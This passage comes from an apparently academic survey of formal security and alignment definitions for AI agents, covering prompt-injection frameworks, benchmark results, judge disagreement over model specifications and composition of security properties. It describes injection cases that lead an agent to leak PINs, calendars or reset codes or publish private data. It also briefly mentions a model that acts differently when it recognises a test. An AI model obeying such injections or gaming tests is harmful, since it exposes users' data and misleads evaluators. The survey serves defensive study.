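Williams and colleagues came close to this goal for one distinguisher. They simulated the results of a coding model's actions, such as reading files, and showed another model a real and a simulated version of the same final turn. The second model mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked extra information, such as a copy of the code and the original conversation, the error rate was only 11.6%. *Improving Evaluation Realism with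 Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method in which a copy of the tested model suggests how to make each simulated step more realistic.

But the bound requires every efficient algorithm to fail, and these experiments try only a few. The bound also allows rare failures. With ε = 1%, a behaviour that never occurs in tests could still occur in 1 million of 100 million real conversations. A signature backdoor fits easily within this allowance if its owner uses it rarely, and tests miss it because they never include the signed inputs.

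## Real-versus-ideal definitions already written for AI agents

No one has written a full specification of an ideal assistant, but some existing definitions don't need one because they cover only a single danger. Most of them concern prompt injection attacks on AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a mailbox or a web browser. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that the agent reads as data, and the agent follows them. Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarise an email, and the email contains an instruction to open a page on the attacker's website with Alice's account number in the address. If the agent obeys, the number appears in the attacker's server log.

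Noninterference, the condition that nothing the attacker receives depends on Alice's private data, is too strict for a useful agent. It rules out an assistant that uses Alice's calendar to answer meeting requests from strangers, even if Alice wants it to.

### A reference agent that never obeys

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a more flexible definition for agents that plan first and act later. A trusted planner turns Alice's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a trusted monitor then allows or denies every tool call and every read of untrusted text. Dongol compares the real agent with a reference agent instead of an ideal assistant. The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is *relatively secure* if every leak it has is also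 a leak of the reference agent.

For a run r, let Sec(r) be the secrets, Act(r) what the attacker sends and Obs(r) what he observes. Two runs leak the difference between secrets σ₁ and σ₂, written leak(r₁, r₂, σ₁, σ₂), if

Sec(r₁) = σ₁, Sec(r₂) = σ₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂).

In other words, the attacker does the same thing both times but sees something different. The agent is relatively secure if

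for all runs r₁, r₂ of the agent and all σ₁, σ₂ with leak(r₁, r₂, σ₁, σ₂),
there are runs r₁′, r₂′ of the reference agent with leak(r₁′, r₂′, σ₁, σ₂).

Each reference run must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the run it matches, but the attacker may send the reference agent different messages. Similarly, a simulator may replace a corrupted party's input.

This freedom determines the result in Dongol's Meeting Reply example. Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The attacker sends an email that contains the instruction "send your calendar" but doesn't request a meeting, and the agent obeys, so the attacker sees different replies in two runs with different calendars. The reference agent ignores that email, but it replies with the calendar if the attacker sends a genuine meeting request, so it can leak the same difference. Alice's agent is therefore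 relatively secure, even though it sent the calendar to someone who hadn't requested a meeting.

In the Reset Code example, the agent also has access to a password reset code, and the injected instruction is to include the code in the reply. In two runs with the same calendar but different codes, the real agent's replies differ. The reference agent never sends the code, whatever email it receives, so no reference runs can match this leak, and relative security fails.

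The definition also lets one study disclosure without considering injections. Dongol proves that if the reference agent in Meeting Reply reveals at most the calendar, then a relatively secure agent does too.

### A whole secret for one bit

Relative security considers which pairs of secrets the attacker can tell apart, but not how much he learns in one run. In an example based on Dongol's, the plan is to read a guess from the attacker and tell him whether it equals Alice's four-digit PIN. An injection makes the real agent send him the PIN. The attacker can also tell any two PINs apart with the reference agent, by guessing one of them. The real agent therefore counts as relatively secure, even though the attacker learns the whole PIN instead of one bit.

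The order of the quantifiers causes this problem. The attacker's message to the reference agent may depend on the two secrets, whereas the stand-alone definition for protocols requires one simulator for all inputs. Dongol's stricter version, *uniform* relative security, requires a fixed rule for turning the attacker's messages to the real agent into messages to the reference agent. The rule fixes the guess before anyone chooses the PINs, and the reference agent gives the same reply for any two PINs that differ from the guess. The PIN agent fails this version, but Meeting Reply still satisfies it.

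### Taking tools away before reading

One way to achieve relative security is a *fence*, a rule by which the monitor withdraws certain tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. According to Dongol's fence theorem, an agent with a fence is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if

- every injected instruction is a single call to one of the withdrawn tools,
- no trusted input gives these tools back, and
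- the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, which cannot depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses.

The theorem covers finite runs and an *event-level* attacker, who sees the contents and order of the messages that reach him but not their timing. It requires that he cannot see denied calls. For runs that never end, it also requires that the model does not obey injections forever.

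The proof matches each run of the real agent with one run of the reference agent. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor denies it and the reference agent waits. Every other step is the same, so the attacker sees the same thing in both runs. The fence is therefore also uniformly secure.

The agent has to give up its sending tool before it reads the attacker's email. If it reads the email and then a secret while it still has the tool, an injection in the email can make it send the secret. Giving up the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret is still too late, because the agent's memory may already contain private data.

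The condition that each injection is a single call also matters. Suppose the plan is to send the attacker's email back to him, so the sending tool has to remain available. An injected program can overwrite the stored email with a secret without calling any tool, and carrying out the plan then sends him the secret. Dongol shows that a sandbox that discards everything the injected program writes prevents this.

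Dongol applies the theorem to a reported attack on an agent connected to GitHub, a website for sharing code. Someone asks the agent to look at the issues users have filed about a public project. One issue contains an instruction to publish private data in a pull request, a public proposal to change the code. A fence that withdraws the tool for creating pull requests stops the attack but also blocks any legitimate pull request the task requires.

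The definition doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the same tools. A monitor that denies every call therefore satisfies the definition, just as a protocol that never delivers a message can realise the secure-messaging functionality. One has to check separately that the agent can complete its tasks. Taking away a tool can even make an agent insecure under the definition. If the plan openly sends the attacker a secret, an injection that sends it by another route adds no leak. But if the monitor withdraws only the tool that the plan uses, the injected agent can still leak the secret by the second route, while the reference agent no longer leaks it.

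### Twenty-five verdicts

Dongol analyses 25 small example agents. Ten are relatively secure, nine leak, and the verdict for the other six depends on what the attacker can observe or on further assumptions. Eight of the ten secure verdicts cover only the attacks in the example, although the fence theorems give general results for two of those eight.

The approval examples show how much the attacker's view matters. If Alice approves the next use of the sending tool, an injection can use her approval to send a secret s. If she instead approves the exact reply, the monitor allows the injected call only when s equals that reply. The attacker receives the approved reply either way, so an event-level attacker learns nothing. But when s equals the reply, the reply arrives one step early, so a *step-level* attacker, who sees timing, learns that s is the reply.

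The event-level definition also misses some leaks, because it compares only runs in which the same number of messages reach the attacker between reads. For example, an injection could make the agent send a message only if a secret bit is 0. Any real recipient would notice whether the message arrived, but the definition never compares the run where the bit is 0 with the run where it is 1.

The examples also include *spotlighting*, a defence that marks untrusted text and tells the language model not to obey it. In Dongol's model, the attacker chooses how the language model responds to text, so he can make it ignore the marks. Spotlighting therefore leaks unless one assumes that the language model does not obey marked text. Another defence tags private data and blocks messages that contain it. It fails if the plan sends the public number 1 or 0 depending on a model's answer, because an injection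 can make that answer depend on a secret.

The Isabelle development covers the full theory and all the examples in about 31,600 lines. Dongol generated its theorems and proofs with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Isabelle checked every proof, and people checked that the definitions and theorems in the paper match those in Isabelle.

Most importantly, the framework excludes agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent. Dongol also excludes hijacking, in which an injection makes the agent do something harmful without leaking anything. An agent that deletes Alice's files on an attacker's instructions can therefore count as relatively secure. The framework also doesn't cover multi-agent systems, probabilistic guarantees, planner mistakes, or tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine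 run by the attacker.

### A gap measured with marked strings

A definition closer to the cryptographic template appears in Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*. In their real world, a model receives the user's instruction and untrusted text that has passed through a defence, and produces an output y. In the ideal world, a trusted party receives the same instruction but only the permitted information from the untrusted text, and produces y\*. A fixed test, Bad, outputs 1 if an output breaks the policy. The gap between the worlds is

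| Pr[Bad(y) = 1] − Pr[Bad(y\*) = 1] |.

Alpay and Alpay use a single test in place of all efficient distinguishers, so an agent that answers every request with nonsense can have a gap of 0. They also assume that the trusted party never breaks the policy, rather than writing a program for it, so the gap is just the real agent's violation rate. Their main definition doesn't use a trusted party. It requires the violation rate to change by at most ε when the attacker's text replaces harmless text with the same permitted leakage.

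Their experiment used two small open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, and three kinds of attack with eight tasks each. An injection asked the model to output a marker string, to reveal a marked secret belonging to another customer, or to select a forbidden tool. Each attack had a harmless counterpart, which made 576 runs across six defence settings. No harmless run produced a violation. The table gives the number of violations in the 16 attack runs for each combination:

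| Defence | Marker | Secret | Forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Delimiters around untrusted text | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Filter for suspicious lines | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Removal of other customers' data | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Removal of forbidden tool names | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| All combined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Delimiters, which work like spotlighting, gave no overall protection, with 21 violations compared with 18 without a defence. The difference is too small to show that delimiters increase violations. The zeros for the combined defence are also weak evidence, because it deletes the strings that the test looks for and the model could fail only by inventing them. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that the test misses paraphrased secrets and that larger models or longer tasks may give different results.

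### Oracles that judge each action

Instead of comparing two worlds, Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define when an agent's next action is secure. They use five oracle functions, which they compare to ideal functionalities because the functions specify what a defence would need to know, even if nobody can compute it perfectly. One function identifies the inputs that acted as instructions for the action, and another traces inputs to their sources. The other three extract the user's objective and judge whether the run so far (H_Tr) and the next action (H_a) serve it. An action is secure if

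1. the objective is permitted and H_Tr = 1,
2. H_a = 1,
3. every source of an instruction behind the action is authenticated, or H_a = 1, and
4. the action sends data only where the permissions allow.

The third condition adds nothing to the second, because any action with H_a = 1 satisfies both. This contradicts one of Siu and colleagues' examples, in which an agent ordering ingredients finds an instruction on a recipe website to use a particular payment card. They say that paying with this card serves the task but is a violation, because only the user may choose the card. Under the formula, the payment is secure if it meets the other conditions. Deleting "or H_a = 1" would fix this example, but an agent that followed the recipe's oven temperature would then violate the condition too.

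An ideal functionality produces the correct outputs, whereas these oracles only check what the agent does. The definition is therefore a list of properties and, like such lists in cryptography, it can leave out something that security requires. Siu and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and found that every documented attack violates at least one property, but they say they cannot prove that the list is sufficient. In an example they give of what it misses, an agent copies a sensitive file into a project folder and later opens the whole folder to everyone. Each action may serve the task, but together they expose the file.

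### A UC proof for the messages around agents

Full universal composability is possible if the definition covers only the protocol agents use to communicate. *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) proves in the UC framework that its protocols securely realise a model of communication under policies that users set. These policies limit which agents may contact each other, the number of sessions, the number of messages per session, and the time agents may work on a task. The protocols also make every message attributable to its sender and are designed to resist attackers with quantum computers.

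Message limits rely on hash chains. An agent starts with a secret value s₀ and repeatedly applies a hash function H to get s₁ = H(s₀), s₂ = H(s₁) and s₃ = H(s₂). The agent commits to s₃ at the start of a session, then reveals s₂, s₁ and s₀ with its first three messages. The recipient can check each value by hashing it but cannot work out the next one in advance. A chain of this length allows three messages.

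The adversary controls the network and may corrupt agents before they communicate, and corrupted agents can do anything. The proof therefore doesn't depend on how a model behaves, just as when one treats a model as a corrupted party. But the policies limit the number of messages, not their content, so an agent allowed three messages can use the first to send its owner's secrets to a permitted contact. Avizheh and colleagues also trust the users and the certificate authority, which vouches for public keys. They assume that the provider running the system follows the protocol, and they don't analyse what it learns.

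### Games that assume a judge

The most general of these frameworks uses games instead of an ideal world. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, describe any AI system, from a classifier to an agent, as an *AIOracle* with two algorithms. LEARN turns training data into a model, and INFER uses the model to answer a prompt. They assume a predicate φ that decides whether a result is acceptable, which they can divide into

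φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂,

where φ₁ stands for helpfulness and φ₂ for harmlessness.

One game tests *completeness*, meaning that the system behaves as expected without an adversary. The other tests security against an adversary who may be allowed to see the model, tamper with its training data or add text to its input. The completeness game addresses a weakness of relative security, because an agent whose monitor blocks every call would fail this game if φ requires it to finish its task.

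Villa and colleagues prove two main results. First, existing approaches to keeping training data confidential conflict with completeness. They argue that hiding from users what a model has learned makes it less useful, so developers should leave private data out of training or restrict the resulting model to authorised users. Second, dividing φ into separate requirements is sound for both completeness and security, so a designer can assign the requirements to different modules and combine the guarantees, much as cryptographers prove a protocol secure piece by piece.

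These proofs don't show that any existing model is helpful or harmless, because they take φ as given. Villa and colleagues say that neither correctness nor usefulness can be defined algorithmically for systems with many purposes. If a user asks about her next meeting, "the one after your current meeting" is correct but useless. They also accept that φ depends on who writes it. If a developer's objectives include claiming that elephants can fly, a system that makes this claim meets that objective.

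### Where correct behaviour comes from

All five frameworks take some account of correct behaviour from outside the definition:

| Framework | What it takes as given |
|---|---|
| Dongol | A correct plan |
| Alpay and Alpay | A test for forbidden outputs |
| Siu and colleagues | Oracles that judge objectives and actions |
| Avizheh and colleagues | Permissions and budgets set by users |
| Villa and colleagues | The predicate φ |

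The frameworks are most precise about confidentiality (what information may reach an attacker) and authority (which tools an agent may use and whose instructions it may follow). A user can state many of these rules as permissions, and ordinary software can enforce some of them. The frameworks are less precise about the quality of the agent's work. In Dongol's language, a summary is a function that the plan applies to the email, and the real and reference agents use the same function. If that function produces a false summary of every email, both agents mislead Alice in the same way, and the real one can still be relatively secure.

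## What a specification of an ideal assistant would need

Someone still has to define correct behaviour, which is hard even for a small job such as booking a business trip. The ideal functionality F below is a travel assistant for Alice, whose employer pays for her trips up to a limit. Several of its rules follow OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave.

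1. Accept requests from Alice and a spending limit from her employer. If the two conflict, the limit wins. Treat all other text, including websites and emails, as data.
2. Read which hours are free in Alice's calendar, and read her name and passport number. Read nothing else about her.
3. Send the route and dates to the sellers. The adversary plays the sellers, so it may return any offers it likes, or none. Keep the price, times and cancellation terms of each offer and discard the rest.
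4. Remove the offers that exceed the limit or clash with the calendar. **From those that remain, choose the one that Alice would endorse.**
5. If the chosen offer costs more than $300 or is non-refundable, show it to Alice and wait for her approval.
6. Send the chosen seller Alice's name, her passport number and the exact price, and enter the trip in her calendar.
7. If no offer remains or Alice declines, book nothing and tell her why.

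### The line that is not a program

A programmer could write every step except the sentence in bold. Suppose Alice has a meeting in Lisbon at 2 p.m. on Thursday, and three refundable flights remain. One costs $180 and lands at 12:40 p.m. after a tight connection. A direct flight for $260 lands just before midnight on Wednesday, and another for $290 lands at 10 a.m. on Thursday but leaves at dawn. The flight she would endorse depends on how well she sleeps, how much the meeting matters and whether she wants to be at home on Wednesday evening.

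Most of an assistant's usefulness depends on that sentence, and nobody knows how to write it. If we replaced it with a definite rule, such as "choose the cheapest flight that lands at least three hours before the meeting", F would book the midnight arrival to save $30, and Alice would need a hotel. F could instead show her all the offers and let her pick, which is also well defined, but any travel website already does that.

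The other steps have smaller gaps. Under the Model Spec, text from tools and quotations has no authority unless an instruction with authority grants it some. If Alice says "follow the conference's travel advice", the conference website gains some authority, but how much is unclear. The assistant should probably book the hotel the website recommends, but it should not send her passport if the website asks for it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention a clarification from October 2025 that models may sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects. This is sensible, but it makes step 1 depend on Alice's intentions too.

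Step 3 limits what outsiders can influence. A seller can win the booking by cutting its price but not by writing "ignore the other offers" in its description, because F discards descriptions. The seller can still lie about an arrival time, because F accepts the times it receives without checking them. A real assistant that relies on a false timetable could therefore realise F perfectly, just as the voting and search protocols realise functionalities with harmful permissions.

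### What the definition demands

A real-versus-ideal definition that uses F must specify what F does in every possible interaction, because the environment E may do anything. F's program doesn't cover the case where the return flight sells out after F has paid for the outbound one. A default of stopping and asking would complete the program, and the Model Spec similarly tells models to default to inaction if two of its highest-level rules conflict. But inaction isn't always safe, because Alice may be on a plane and unable to answer, which would leave her with an outbound flight and no return.

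F must also allow for several good answers. If Alice would be happy with either of two flights and F always books the first, E can distinguish F from an assistant that always books the second, with advantage 1. If F tosses a coin, an assistant that always books the same flight still gives E an advantage of 1/2. One solution is to specify a set A(x) of acceptable bookings for each situation x. For any efficient rule c that always picks a member of A(x), let F_c be the functionality that uses c in step 4. An assistant meets the specification if it UC-realises F_c for some c.

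This freedom can leak information. Suppose window and aisle seats are equally acceptable, and c picks the window seat exactly when Alice is busy on Friday. The airline then learns something about her calendar that F was not meant to send, even though every booking is acceptable. The specification therefore has to restrict what c may depend on, as well as what it may choose.

Someone also has to decide which differences in output matter. "Your flight leaves at 9:05" and "Booked! Departure is 9:05" mean the same to Alice, but E can distinguish them. One could first pass each output through a function J that keeps only the flight, the price, the data disclosed and the questions asked. But the definition then no longer protects anything that J removes. If J removes wording, an assistant could tell Alice that no cheaper flight existed when one did, and still satisfy the definition. Catching this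 would require J to include a check for misleading messages, which needs a person or another language model.

The specification has to state explicitly what leakage and influence it permits, including any that come from the task itself. Suppose the adversary wants to know whether the employer's limit is $400 or $600, and returns a single offer at $500. If Alice would accept that price, F books the flight when the limit is $600 and books nothing when it is $400, so the adversary learns the limit. Any assistant that obeys the limit and buys from a seller who controls all the offers will reveal something about it, even if the assistant never sends the limit to anyone.

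People who did not write F should choose some of the games that test its permissions, since its author is likely to test only the attacks that F was written to handle. They should also list bookings they consider right or wrong and compare their judgments with F's results.

Finally, the specification needs to state how often each kind of failure is tolerated. "Negligible" error is defined in terms of a security parameter, which a trained model doesn't have, so someone has to choose numbers. The limit should be lower for sending a passport number to a stranger than for booking the wrong seat. Ordinary software can enforce the rule about passports, but the rate of poor flight choices has to be measured by testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 bookings takes about 30,000 consecutive bookings without that failure, and the result holds only for bookings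 like those in the test.

### A careful person as the ideal

The undefined line could refer to a human being. F would give the offers to a careful travel agent and book whatever the travel agent chose. Written specifications already use human comparisons. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* compares the intended assistant to a "high-integrity human assistant", and the release notes compare an AI agent's authority to that of a consultant working under an agreed scope.

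This ideal can be tested, because evaluators can give human agents and a model the same requests and ask judges to tell the bookings apart. But different agents choose differently, so F has to specify which agent, with what information and how much time. F also inherits the agent's weaknesses. If a forged email from an airline would fool the agent, the ideal world permits that attack. If the agent enters a wrong date in 2% of bookings, a distinguisher can tell a model that never does so from F with advantage 0.02, so the definition penalises the model for making fewer mistakes. A model could also pass the comparison with human agents by imitating them only when it recognises a test.

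Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed that an agent should be directed by approval instead. In each situation, an *approval-directed* agent takes the action a with the highest expected value of

R(a) = the rating its overseer would give to a after considering it at length.

With Alice as the overseer, this is almost exactly the line missing from F. She only has to recognise the best flight, not find it herself. But R describes a judgment that she never makes. If there are 200 possible itineraries and she needs ten minutes for each, rating them all would take over 33 hours, so the agent must predict her ratings from a few real ones. R also doesn't specify what she is supposed to know when she judges. She might approve of the tight connection on Monday and regret it on Thursday. If a seller's false claim would survive her long consideration, it would also distort the ideal.

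Christiano's *HCH*, short for "humans consulting HCH", is meant to lift the limit on what a single person can work out. A human H answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers each of H's questions as H would with the help of the same machine. A version with finite depth is easier to write down:

- HCH₀(q) is H's answer to q without help.
- HCH_k(q) is H's answer to q when H can put further questions to HCH_(k−1).

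For Alice's trip, one copy of H might check for strikes and another might compare cancellation terms, and each could pass smaller questions to other copies. If every copy above the lowest level asks three questions, HCH₄ involves 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 copies.

HCH has the form of an ideal functionality. It is a short program that nobody can run in practice, and it specifies an answer to every question once H is fixed. But it doesn't define H, and it may multiply H's mistakes. If each of the 121 copies independently errs 1% of the time, the chance that none errs is 0.99^121, or about 30%. Copies that check each other's work could do much better, but any trick that fools H would fool them all. A composition theorem cannot show whether such a process would make wise decisions, because that is an empirical question about people.

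### Rules in ordinary language

AI companies have mostly chosen to write rules. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, count only two official, updated and public documents of this kind, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They chose the Model Spec for their experiments because it ranks its rules explicitly and has clearer headings. These features also make it easier to compare with a program than the constitution is.

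OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation", which would also describe an ideal functionality. The Model Spec has strict rules, and defaults that users can change. The resemblance is limited because it handles unclear cases with lists of considerations, such as keeping actions reversible and proportionate. OpenAI says that "be honest" is a good value but not a complete decision procedure, and it doesn't expect to reduce everything that matters about behaviour to explicit rules. OpenAI also treats the Model Spec as a target for roughly the next three months. The release notes list four updates between September 2025 and August 2026, so an assistant can be indistinguishable from one version of the ideal but distinguishable from the next.

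OpenAI has taken a step towards independent checks. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that test 225 clauses of OpenAI's Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply using the Model Spec and a short note on what compliance means for that prompt. Researchers checked the notes by writing sample replies, having people label them and comparing the labels with the automated grades. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

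Guo and Wolfe say the notes should be unnecessary in theory, because the Model Spec is sufficient, but make grading more accurate in practice. This suggests that the Spec's text doesn't yet determine the verdict for every reader. The prompts are also simple and everyday, with no attacks and no tasks in which the model acts for the user, so they leave out most of what F covers.

### How far judges disagree

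If a language model plays the role of J, its reading of the rules becomes part of the definition. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested such readings in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), using requests designed to bring values into conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models turn them into more than 410,000 scenarios. For example, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models replied, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each reply favoured each of the two values.

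Three judges then received the full Model Spec and assessed 5,000 replies from OpenAI's models. Claude 4 Sonnet found 48.1% of them problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of replies. Random yes-or-no verdicts at these rates would agree about half the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

Many of the disagreements came from different readings of the text rather than carelessness. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. o3 accepted the reply because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established theories is inaccurate. The Model Spec calls for factual accuracy but apparently doesn't settle whether an omission counts as inaccurate.

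The scenarios also revealed a defect in the set A(x) of acceptable replies, which sometimes seems to be empty. Some information is risky but has legitimate uses in research, so providing it breaks a safety rule and refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions. By majority verdict, all five OpenAI models failed in 0.7% of the scenarios on which they differed least and in 9.7% of those on which they differed most. Badly trained models could also fail together, but the cases that Zhang and colleagues examined include real contradictions.

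In other scenarios, the set of acceptable responses A(x) is too large. When a user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing, but the judges passed every response. An assistant could therefore realise this part of the specification while being far less helpful than it should be.

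These rates come from deliberately awkward requests to models that are now old, but newer models still have the problem. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled real chatbot conversations using detailed definitions of harm, and 191 disagreements remained. In most of the sample that people checked, each model cited a different provision of the same document, and a human could decide only by bringing in a view of how suspicious to be of the user. Adding detail to the definitions doesn't resolve such cases if the text never states how suspicious to be.

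Automated judges sometimes disagree with people about requirements that people apply consistently. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compared three judges with human annotators on 180 replies, 20 for each of nine written requirements. Agreement with the annotators ranged from 71.7% for GPT-5.4 to 82.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. The annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time on whether a reply's tone was flattering, but all three judges agreed with them much less often. Such a requirement may be clear enough for a specification but still too hard for an automated J.

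A single judge can also disagree with itself. Liao and colleagues gave six judges a simplified Model Spec of 57 rules and 500 scenarios. Each judge assessed every rule separately and also assessed the whole set at once. With 1 for a violation, 1/2 for "unsure" and 0 for no violation, the verdicts are consistent if

verdict on the whole set = highest verdict on any single rule.

They were inconsistent in 40% to 80% of scenarios, compared with roughly 10% to 30% for sets of two rules. In one scenario, a model told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking the rule about regulated advice when it was given that rule alone, but flagged no violation when it was given all 57.

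Part of the increase may come from checking more rules. A judge that wrongly and independently flags each rule 2% of the time will flag at least one of 57 rules in 1 − 0.98^57 ≈ 68% of scenarios. But Liao and colleagues also compared verdicts on the same rule in both settings. Verdicts changed by a statistically significant amount for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, almost always towards leniency in the full set. With the full set, all six judges were less likely to find a violation of the rule against the model pursuing its own objectives.

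This matters for modular designs such as Villa and colleagues', which divide the predicate φ into separate requirements. When one of these judges serves as φ, dividing the rules changes its verdicts. Requiring the judge to go through the rules one at a time reduced inconsistency for three models and increased it for two. Training the judge and rewriting the rules both helped, so the problem seems to lie partly with the judge and partly with the rules.

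### Objections to defining alignment this way

In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), Shafi Goldwasser says she doesn't know what "aligning with human values" means, "since human values seem to be a moving target".

A functionality can handle some of this change by treating values as inputs. If Alice starts to prefer trains, her request changes and F stays the same. People can also agree on a program for one purpose without agreeing on what is good in general, just as the designers of a voting protocol don't need a theory of democracy. OpenAI reports that its staff can often reach consensus once they write down a trade-off precisely. But its staff all work for one company, and OpenAI concedes in the same document that there is often no morally correct answer that everyone can agree on. When Alice's wishes conflict with other people's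 interests, F has to specify which take priority, and Goldwasser's objection still applies.

Another objection is that an ideal based on human ability limits how useful the assistant can be. This is true if the ideal is to imitate a person, but F can also set a condition on the output without being able to produce an output that meets it. For example, F could accept any itinerary that costs at most $20 more than the cheapest suitable one on sale. No person could reliably find such an itinerary among millions of combinations, but a computer can check the condition. This approach works only where checking is feasible. For a medical treatment or a research plan, there may be nobody who can recognise the best answer, and the specification then needs either something like HCH or a lower standard.

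In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Carlsmith defines success by outcomes. Roughly, people solve the problem if they build superintelligent AI agents, can safely use the agents' main abilities, gain access to the main benefits and avoid losing control to AI systems that seek power against their designers' and users' intentions. This definition doesn't specify the AI's motives or require "complete alignment", in which the AI fully shares the values people would endorse after ideal reflection.

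Carlsmith's approach avoids a weakness of written ideals. He imagines a specification whose wording implies that an AI should lie about its safety in a situation its authors never considered. A real-versus-ideal definition would call an AI that lies there aligned, because its behaviour is indistinguishable from the behaviour specified. Carlsmith says it may be unclear what the authors intended in such a case. If the wording implied that the AI should kill everyone, it would be obvious that they had not intended it, and he thinks preventing such flagrant behaviour is often sufficient.

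But one can observe an outcome only after it has happened, whereas a specification gives engineers something to test and enforce beforehand. The two approaches can also work together. If an outcome is efficiently detectable and F almost never leads to it, an assistant that realises F almost never leads to it either. This follows from the argument that carries game-based properties over to protocols. Flagrant outcomes are the easiest to detect. Carlsmith acknowledges that harder cases remain. He thinks some unclear cases of manipulation may have very high stakes, and that people must then either specify the behaviour they want or build AI that reflects as they would have done, which is again the undefined line of F.

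### Whether narrow ideals are enough

The most practical reply to all these objections is to specify narrow tasks, or only the most important parts of them, instead of an ideal assistant. Without the line in bold, F still limits what an assistant can spend and disclose, and whom it obeys. Software outside the model can enforce these limits whatever the model does. A reference agent that ignores injected instructions is a similar partial ideal. For preventing theft and leaks, a partial ideal seems sufficient and is far better than waiting for a definition of human values.

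Narrow tasks still involve judgment. *DRIP-R* (2026) tests how models handle ambiguous shop policies. Three judges ranked the models' work in the same order of quality, but their average scores ranged from 3.10 to 4.17 out of 5. The agreement on order is encouraging, because a definition that compares an assistant with a reference depends more on judging differences than on absolute scores, but it doesn't establish the right decision in a particular case, such as whether a customer should get a refund.

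Even a narrow task can also involve circumstances that its specification doesn't cover. Suppose Alice asks for a one-way ticket for tonight and mentions that she is leaving a violent partner, who can see her calendar. F books the ticket and enters it in the calendar, as step 6 requires. The spending, the disclosure to the seller and the source of the instruction are all correct, and an assistant that does the same passes every comparison with F. A careful travel agent would have stopped before adding the calendar entry. We could add a rule for shared calendars, but Alice needs an assistant that notices the danger even without such a rule.

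## Whether guarantees for single assistants survive combination

Alice's travel assistant will often deal with other assistants, which might include one that sells tickets for the airline and one that checks expenses for her employer. Suppose each has passed its own evaluation. If someone had also proved that each one UC-realises its ideal functionality, then by the composition theorem they would be as safe together as the ideal assistants would be together. Nobody has such a proof for an AI model, and an evaluation is a poor substitute, because systems that behave well alone can behave badly when connected, as computer scientists found with ordinary software in the 1980s.

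### Two secure programs that leak together

For programs that make unpredictable choices, one version of noninterference requires that changing the secret inputs never changes which public outputs are possible. McCullough's *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) showed that two programs can each meet a condition of this kind, yet the system formed by connecting them can violate it.

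UC Davis' *Lecture 13, April 27* (2026) gives an example with two programs called cat and dog. In a simplified version, cat receives secret messages from its owner, and both programs can send secret messages at unpredictable times. Cat eventually sends dog a public stop signal. Each program then counts the secret messages it has sent and received, and publishes 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd.

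Neither program leaks anything on its own. Whatever secret messages cat receives, it may have sent an odd or an even number, so both bits remain possible. The same is true of dog. Now connect the two, so that each program's secret messages go to the other and arrive before the count. If the owner sent k messages and the programs exchanged m, then

cat's bit = (k + m) mod 2
dog's bit = m mod 2.

The number m hides k in cat's bit as a one-time pad would, but dog publishes the pad. The two bits therefore differ exactly when k is odd, so anyone who sees two different bits knows that the owner sent something.

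Cat was secure only if the recipient of its secret messages published nothing about them. The UC definition does not assume this. If the functionality keeps k secret, cat alone fails the definition, because an environment can take dog's role, count m and subtract it.

The leak also depends on feedback, where messages flow in both directions. If dog sent its d messages to somebody else instead of cat, the two bits would differ when k + d is odd, and k would stay hidden because d is unpredictable. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference always survives composition without feedback. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, similarly found that several related properties generally survive when systems run side by side or in a chain, but not with feedback. One exception is separability, which survives even with feedback and roughly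 requires any possible secret activity to be compatible with any possible public activity.

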